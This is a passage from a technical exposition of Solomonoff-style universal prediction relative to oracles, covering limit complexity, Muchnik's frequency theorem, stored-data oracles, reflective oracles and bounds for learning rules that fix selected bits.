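    ask H whether this would push the value of the empty string above 1 for any such n
    if it would not, make the change and keep it
```

H can answer the question because a single finite stage would confirm a violation. Any finite number of accepted changes all hold in the same modified prior for large n, so the accepted values are consistent and determine a semimeasure. A computer with H can approximate this semimeasure from below, so M^H dominates it. The semimeasure is also at least as large as the lower limit, because if M[n](x) is at least b for every n ≥ N, the proposed change alters nothing and the procedure accepts it.

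The free number n is still an extra input. Downey, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Limit Complexities, Minimal Descriptions, and n-Randomness*, remove it. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes a universal prefix machine print x and halt, K(x, n) the same for the pair of x and n, and K^H(x) the same for x when programs can use H. Up to a constant,

K^H(x) = the upper limit of K(x, n) − K(n), as n → ∞.

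The right-hand side contains only ordinary program lengths. By Levin's coding theorem, we can also write it using m, the probability of halting with a given output. Up to a constant factor, m^H(x) is the lower limit of m(x, n)/m(n), which is an ordinary conditional probability of x given n. Repeating the construction with programs that can query H gives the values for H′, as an upper limit of differences between upper limits.

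The proof is harder than for the earlier theorem because K(x, n) − K(n) corresponds to giving the programs a shortest program for n, not just n itself. Shortest programs carry information about halting, and Downey and colleagues prove that any infinite, limit computable set of them is enough to solve the halting problem. They therefore had to show that this extra information does not change the upper limit.

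### Frequencies in a computable list

The mathematician Andrej Muchnik found a more concrete way to obtain H-relative probabilities, published in 1987. Let f be a function that assigns a whole number to each of 0, 1, 2, …, and define the limit frequency of x as

freq_f(x) = the lower limit, as n → ∞, of (the number of i < n with f(i) = x) / n.

On the toy machine, let f(i) be 1 if the program 1111 has written nothing by step i, and 0 otherwise. The first 101 values are 1 and all later ones are 0. The frequency of 1 is about 0.0001 over the first million values, and its limit is 0. For the program 1110, every value is 1 and the limit is 1. The limit frequency therefore determines whether a program ever writes anything, which is a halting question, but the first 101 values are the same for both programs.

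Muchnik's theorem is about semimeasures of the discrete kind, in which the values of all whole numbers add up to at most 1. It has two parts:

- If a program computes f(i) for every i, then freq_f is a discrete semimeasure that is lower semicomputable relative to H.
- Every discrete semimeasure that is lower semicomputable relative to H equals freq_f for some such f.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) constructs m, the largest discrete semimeasure up to a constant factor, with a machine that picks another machine at random and runs it. If the chosen machine can use the halting oracle H, the result is m^H. By Muchnik's theorem, some computable list of whole numbers has exactly m^H as its limit frequencies. A program can print this list without H, but no finite part of the list determines any of the limit frequencies.

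Given N and b, a computer with H can decide whether the frequency of x stays above b from N onwards, because any counterexample would appear after finitely many values. By searching through all N and b, it obtains rising estimates of freq_f(x).

For the second part, let μ be a discrete semimeasure that a computer with access to H can approximate from below. We want an ordinary program that approximates μ well enough to print a list with the right frequencies. It runs all programs in parallel and numbers the stages so that exactly one program halts at each stage. At stage t, it restarts the calculation of μ and runs it for t steps. When the calculation queries H about a program with a lower number than the one that has just halted, it answers from its list of halted programs. At any other query, it stops the calculation. It also ignores any increase that would push the total above 1. The result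 is a finite table of values.

At infinitely many stages, all the answers used are correct. After any stage, there is a lowest-numbered program that has not yet halted but will. When it halts, no program with a lower number can halt later, so every answer the computer takes from its list is right, and no value in the table exceeds μ. At other stages, some values may be too high. But for any b below μ(x), the calculation that raises the value of x to b depends on finitely many questions, so from some stage onwards the table gives x at least b. The lower limit of the table's values for x is therefore μ(x).

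The program then prints one block of numbers per stage. In each block it spreads the numbers evenly, in the proportions given by the table, and fills any remaining places with numbers it has not used as filler before. If each block is much longer than everything before it, the frequencies at the end of a block are close to that stage's table, and the frequencies between block ends are close to averages of neighbouring tables. The frequencies therefore converge to the values of μ.

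Bienvenu and colleagues extend part of this to programs that never return a value for some i. If the missing values still count towards n, freq_f may not be lower semicomputable relative to H, but it is bounded above by a discrete semimeasure that is.

The same methods also link ordinary program lengths to randomness relative to H, which means passing every test that a computer with H can carry out. A theorem of Miller and of Nies, Stephan and Terwijn considers descriptions on a machine whose programs have a marked end. It shows that a sequence is random relative to H exactly if, for some constant c, infinitely many of its prefixes have no description more than c bits shorter than the prefix. Ω is not random relative to H, because a computer with H can print it. The gap between n and the length of the shortest description of Ω's first n bits therefore grows without limit on the marked-end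 machine, whereas on a prefix machine the shortest program is never more than a constant number of bits shorter than n.

### Stored data as an oracle

The definition of M^A does not require A to be hard to compute. Ebtekar and colleagues use the same construction for stored data, such as software, datasets and a snapshot of the web. They write the data as an infinite bit sequence q and define M^q(x) as the probability that the universal machine writes output beginning with x when q is on its extra tape and its program is generated by coin flips.

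With q available, a short program can point to a long text instead of containing it. Ebtekar and colleagues list ways to specify *Hamlet*, from longest to shortest: the full text, a compressed file, a download command, and the words "Text of Hamlet". The last three work only for a reader who already has, respectively, the right software, an internet connection, or the play memorised.

Let μ_p be a rival predictor whose code, including any data built into it, is p. Let M^(p,q) be the universal prior when programs can consult both p and q. The information that p holds about the data x beyond q is

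I(p : x | q) = log( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

The regret of M^q against the rival then satisfies

log loss of M^q − log loss of μ_p ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine. To see why, note that a machine that can read p can do whatever the rival does, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least 2^(−c) · μ_p(x). Taking logarithms and subtracting the loss of M^q gives the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper version that also subtracts the information q holds about x beyond p, so M^q may come out ahead if its stored data are better than the rival's.

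Suppose the data are the text of *Hamlet* and the rival's code contains the play, so it predicts every bit with certainty. Suppose also that the shortest program for the text without stored data is 400,000 bits long. If q is all zeros, the rival may lead by about 400,000 bits. If q contains the play at a 40-bit address, a program made of that address and some fixed instructions prints it, so the log loss of M^q is at most 40 bits plus a constant. The rival keeps its full lead on an unpublished play that is in its code but not in q.

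Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of such a lead a program can create. Suppose a program r generates the rival's code from q and random bits. For any fixed x, let I be the information the generated code contains about x beyond what q contains. The average of 2^I is at most 2^(|r| + c), so the chance that I exceeds |r| + c by 20 bits or more is at most one in a million. A rival with the halting sequence in its code could gain an unlimited lead on z, but no program can generate that sequence from ordinary data. If all physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume here, no design process can generate it either.

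### A finite data oracle is a change of machine

Real stored data are finite. If q is a finite text followed by zeros, we can build the text into a machine V that needs no extra tape. V is also universal, and its prior is exactly M^q. So adding a finite data oracle is the same as choosing a different universal machine.

A data oracle does not solve the halting problem, because a program can already contain any finite text. The first 10,000 bits of Ω would be enough to work out which programs of up to 10,000 bits halt, as would a table of the answers, but neither is enough to determine in general whether longer programs halt. M^q is therefore just as incomputable as M. Its advantage over M is also limited. An ordinary program can start with a copy of the oracle's text, so the text can reduce the log loss by at most about its own length in bits, however long the data become. A halting oracle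 can reduce the log loss without any such limit, as z shows.

The limit matters little in practice when the text is large. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, more than enough to change every prediction on a short sequence. A forecaster can put interpreters for all available languages into q, which Ebtekar and colleagues regard as an answer to the problem of choosing a universal machine. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the guarantee then depends on what the forecaster already has. Two forecasters with different data still have different priors, and the theorem does not establish whose predictions will be more accurate. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and promise only that no rival the forecaster could realistically build will do much better.

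It also matters whether earlier data go into q or into the observed sequence. Suppose the earlier data are n zeros. If they are the start of the sequence, M's probability that the next bit is 1 tends to zero as n grows, because M gives positive weight to a predictor that always predicts 0. If they are in q and a new sequence begins, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed positive number for every n, because a short program can output 1 without reading q. Each new sequence has its own regret bound, and the bounds add up. Against a predictor with 500 bits of extra information, the bound on total regret is about 5,000 bits for ten new sequences and about 500 for a single continuous one.

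The bound applies only to log loss. Suppose the forecaster must name the next bit instead of giving a probability, always names the bit with the higher probability under M^q, and loses one point per mistake. If each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the forecaster's guess, every guess is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on the same sequence, although neither rule contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a bound for other kinds of loss might also have to count the information that q′, the halting oracle for programs that use q, contains about the data.

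## Reflective oracles: a predictor inside its own class

M belongs to the class it dominates, but no program can calculate its predictions. A hypothesis such as "predict what M predicts, except that every even bit repeats the bit before it" may therefore fall outside the class, and then M's guarantee doesn't cover it. Giving every program an ordinary oracle creates a larger class, whose best predictor is again one that its programs can't calculate. A reflective oracle solves this problem because some of its answers can be random. It yields a class of predictors with a best member whose predictions all the other members can calculate and use.

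*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea for game theory, where two players who try to predict each other by running each other's programs will never finish. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then used reflective oracles to construct a large class of strategies in which players can learn to predict each other.

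### The question and the permitted answers

The machines in this section predict one bit at a time. A machine T reads a history h, the string of bits observed so far. It can flip coins and query the oracle O, and it outputs 0, outputs 1, or runs forever. Let T(0|h) and T(1|h) be the probabilities that T outputs 0 and 1. They add up to less than 1 if T sometimes runs forever on h.

A query consists of a machine T, a history h and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it means "does T output 1 after h with probability greater than p?" Since T can also query the oracle O, O has to answer questions about machines whose outputs can depend on O's answers.

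O is reflective if, for every T and h, there is a number q with

T(1|h) ≤ q ≤ 1 − T(0|h)

such that the answer is always yes when p < q and always no when p > q. When p = q, the oracle may answer at random, with some fixed probability of yes. Repeated queries get independent answers. If T always halts, both ends of the range equal T(1|h), so q is simply the probability that T outputs 1.

For example, let T run the toy machine with the slow program 1111 on coin flips and output the first bit it writes. T outputs 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 11/16, and it runs forever with probability 1/16 because of the silent loop. So q is between 1/4 and 5/16. Every reflective oracle answers yes for p = 0.2 and no for p = 0.4, but the answer for p = 0.3 depends on the oracle.

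### The liar machine

A program can contain its own text, so there is a machine L that queries O on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Chance that O answers yes | Chance that L outputs 1 | Answer the rule requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | no | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | any, even a random one | yes |
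| 1/4 | 3/4 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |

Both definite answers contradict themselves, and so does any random answer other than a fair coin flip. With a fair coin flip, L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the boundary case where the rule allows a random answer. If L used the threshold 1/3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 2/3.

If a machine agrees with the oracle, outputting 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, then at threshold 1/2 the oracle can consistently answer with a definite yes, a definite no or a fair coin flip. The rule therefore allows more than one solution, even for machines that always halt.

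A reflective oracle must satisfy the rule for all queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist. Any assignment of answer probabilities determines how the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the rule permits. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one assignment satisfies the rule given the machine behaviour it produces.

### Completing the lost weight

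A machine with access to O can find q by binary search, halving the interval with each answer as in the search with a halting oracle. If it queries O at q itself, the answer may be random, but q is then an endpoint of the remaining interval either way, so the search still converges to q. The search works even if T doesn't halt, because it never runs T.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this number to complete T. They set

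μ_T(1|h) = q and μ_T(0|h) = 1 − q,

and multiply these conditional probabilities to get the probability of a longer string. The result μ_T loses no weight, so it is a measure. In the toy example, the oracle divides the missing 1/16 between the outputs 0 and 1. Normalisation would give 1 the probability 4/15, which is in the permitted range, but a reflective oracle need not choose that value.

Levin admitted semimeasures because no program can list exactly the computable measures. Completion removes this obstacle, since a program can list all the machines T_1, T_2, …, and each has a completion. These completions are exactly the measures whose conditional probabilities a machine can compute with O. None is missing, because a machine that can compute such a probability can also generate a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and output 1 if the number is below the probability and 0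 if it is above. This machine halts with probability 1, so completion leaves its output probabilities unchanged.

We can call these measures the reflective class of O. It includes every computable measure, whichever reflective oracle we use.

### A best member of the class

Write μ_i for the completion of T_i. The simplest universal predictor for the class is the mixture

½·μ_1(x) + ¼·μ_2(x) + ⅛·μ_3(x) + …

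The weights add up to 1, so the mixture is a measure, and a machine with oracle O can compute its values and predictions to any precision. The mixture is therefore in the reflective class and dominates every member of it.

The weights 2^(−K(i)), which favour machines with short descriptions, take more work. They have only rising estimates and add up to less than 1, so dividing one weighted sum by another would not give rising estimates of a prediction. Wyeth and colleagues instead use a machine Q that refers to itself. After the history h, it outputs the bit a with probability

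Q(a|h) = ( Σ 2^(−K(i)) · μ_i(ha) ) / μ_Q(h).

The denominator is Q's own completed probability for h. Q can compute it by asking the oracle about Q on histories shorter than h, so the definition isn't circular. The numerator has rising estimates, so the whole fraction does too, and that is enough for a machine to output a with the right probability. Completion never lowers an output probability, so μ_Q(a|h) ≥ Q(a|h). Multiplying both sides by μ_Q(h) gives

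μ_Q(ha) ≥ Σ 2^(−K(i)) · μ_i(ha).

So μ_Q dominates the whole class with the desired weights. Kusum calls this predictor ξ^O.

The same construction works with M(ha) as the numerator. It produces a measure in the reflective class that is at least as large as M on every string, so ξ^O dominates M as well. On any data, the log loss of ξ^O exceeds M's by at most a constant number of bits.

Members of the class can use the predictions of ξ^O, but it is less clear whether those predictions contain enough information to reconstruct every member. Kusum builds a variant whose predictions do. It stores the members' conditional probabilities in its own predictions after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on. To store a value v, it predicts a 1 with probability (1 + v)/3. Any sequence begins with at most one of these histories, so the change lowers its probability by at most a factor of 3, which adds at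 most about 1.6 bits of log loss.

### Which step of the diagonal argument fails

The diagonal argument needs an adversary that computes the universal predictor's probabilities and uses them to print one fixed sequence z of improbable bits.

A machine with a reflective oracle can compute the predictions of ξ^O, but it cannot always use them to print a fixed sequence z in which every bit is the less likely one. To choose the less likely bit, it must compare a probability with a threshold. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, so different runs may print different sequences. Approximating the prediction to within 0.1 doesn't avoid this, because the binary search may return different approximations on different runs. The diagonal argument therefore fails, because it assumes that this machine, the adversary, always prints the same z.

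An adversary D queries the oracle O on whether ξ^O gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. D's distribution is in the reflective class, so with probability 1 the difference between ξ^O's prediction and D's true output probability tends to zero. But whenever ξ^O predicts anything other than exactly 1/2, D's next bit is certain and the difference is more than 1/2, so this can happen only finitely often. After that, ξ^O always predicts exactly 1/2, and the probability that D outputs 1 tends to 1/2. ξ^O still loses one bit per step, but its regret stays bounded because even a predictor that knew D's distribution would lose about as much.

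### Approximating the oracle on an ordinary computer

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries in a fixed order and searches for answer probabilities level by level.

1. At level k, assign each of the first k queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. Run the machines in those queries for k steps, using the assigned probabilities, slightly reduced to allow for rounding, whenever they query the oracle. Stop any run that makes a later query, and tally the outputs.
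3. Reject the assignment if a tally already shows that one of its answers breaks the rule.
4. If the assignment passes, go to level k + 1, where each old probability may change by at most 2^(−k−1). If no permitted extension passes, go back a level and try another assignment.

The search can always go deeper, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives an acceptable assignment at every level. Each level has only finitely many assignments, so the search revises its choice at that level only finitely many times. The assignments therefore converge to a reflective oracle, though no program can determine when the search has made its last revision at a given level.

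Leike and colleagues let the oracle answer at random for any q between T(1|h) and 1 − T(0|h). Their binary search may therefore end at a random point, so they take the average of that point. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the algorithm to the stricter rule with a single q and to alphabets of more than two symbols.

With this oracle, an ordinary computer can produce estimates that converge to the predictions of ξ^O. The estimates cannot converge only from below, for the same reason as with normalised M. While the search goes deeper, its tallies never fall, but backtracking discards them. An intermediate result therefore gives no guaranteed bound on past log loss, unlike a stage estimate of M.

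The search is also hopelessly slow. At level 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible probabilities, which makes about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments.

A machine with this limit-computable oracle O cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, it could also compute O's answer probabilities, since a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function. We could then build a new liar machine that computes, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers yes to a question about the machine's own output, and outputs the opposite of the more likely answer. Its output would be deterministic, so O would have to answer correctly with probability 1, but the machine's output would contradict that answer.

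### What the choice of oracle decides

For a machine that never halts, the rule allows any q from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues show that any measure, computable or not, is the completion of such a machine under some reflective oracle. One such oracle completes the machine to the halting sequence, so machines with access to it can solve the halting problem. By the argument just given, this oracle is not limit computable. All reflective classes contain the computable measures, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether they share any others.

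Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, regard this freedom as a departure from Solomonoff's idea. The oracle assigns the weight of non-halting runs arbitrarily, regardless of how complex the resulting predictions are. For example, a machine with a 20-bit description that loops forever adds nothing to M, but the oracle could complete its output with a very complicated sequence, which would then have a weight of about one in a million.

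This weakens the claim that the prior favours simple hypotheses, since a short description may now refer to something that only the oracle can produce. No regret bound gets weaker, because the weights of the other machines stay the same.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct an oracle without this problem. It answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture, and it does not restore the lost weight. Unlike a reflective oracle, it requires each machine to fix a limit on its number of queries for each output bit before it starts making them, and it works for only one choice of prior.

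### Learning rules that fix only some of the bits

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that M can fail to learn that every even bit repeats the bit before it. The counterexample uses M's own predictions to choose the odd bits. The paper also shows that normalised M learns every computable rule of this kind, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions the rule fixes.

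The ordinary predictor's errors may shrink slowly, however. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for some computable rule, the errors at the fixed positions add up to infinity. They also prove that the squared errors have a finite sum, but their bound on that sum is exponential in the length of the rule's program. For classification rules whose programs run within a fixed computable time limit, they prove a polynomial bound.

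Kusum obtains a linear bound for ξ^O by comparing it with a modified copy of itself. Let f be a program that, after any history, either names the next bit or makes no prediction. Define a new predictor ν as follows:

- If f names a bit, ν gives that bit probability 1.
- If f makes no prediction, ν copies the prediction of ξ^O.

A machine with O can compute the predictions of ξ^O, so it can also compute those of ν. Hence ν is in the reflective class and ξ^O dominates it. On a sequence that obeys the rule, the copied predictions cancel in the ratio of ν to ξ^O. Only the positions that f fixes remain, and dominance gives

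Σ −log ξ^O(correct bit | history) ≤ K(f) + C, over the positions fixed by f,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and C doesn't depend on f or on the data. Leike and Hutter could use this argument only to show that M's predictions have no rising estimates, because a predictor that copies M need not be lower semicomputable.

If K(f) + C is 200 bits, ξ^O can favour the wrong bit at most 200 times at the fixed positions, however long the sequence is. The probabilities it gives to the wrong bits there add up to at most 139. Both bounds hold even if someone who knows every prediction of ξ^O chooses the other bits to make its predictions at the fixed positions as bad as possible. As with M, the constant C may be large, so they may be too weak to be useful for short sequences.

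The argument also covers rules that only limit a probability. Suppose a program gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability that the next bit is 1, say 0.6 and 0.8. The comparison predictor now takes the prediction of ξ^O and moves it to the nearest point in this interval, so a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.6. If the true probability is in the interval, moving a prediction by a distance d lowers the expected log loss by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits. But dominance limits the total gain, and so

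expected sum of d² ≤ 0.35 · (K + C),

where K is now the length of the shortest program for the two bounds. The source of the data must obey the bounds but need not be computable.

When the two bounds are equal, the rule gives an exact probability, such as "after two 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.7". Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the ordinary predictor, normalised M, also learns such rules. Kusum's theorem shows that ξ^O learns them, but does not settle the question for normalised M.

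A similar comparison shows that ξ^O is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it makes infinitely many predictions well inside some range, such as 0.6 to 0.7. If predictions near the ends of the range are given less weight, the proportion of 1s among the bits predicted in that range gets arbitrarily close to the range. If 1s kept appearing too often, a predictor that copied ξ^O but raised these predictions slightly would gain an unlimited lead over ξ^O, which dominance rules out.
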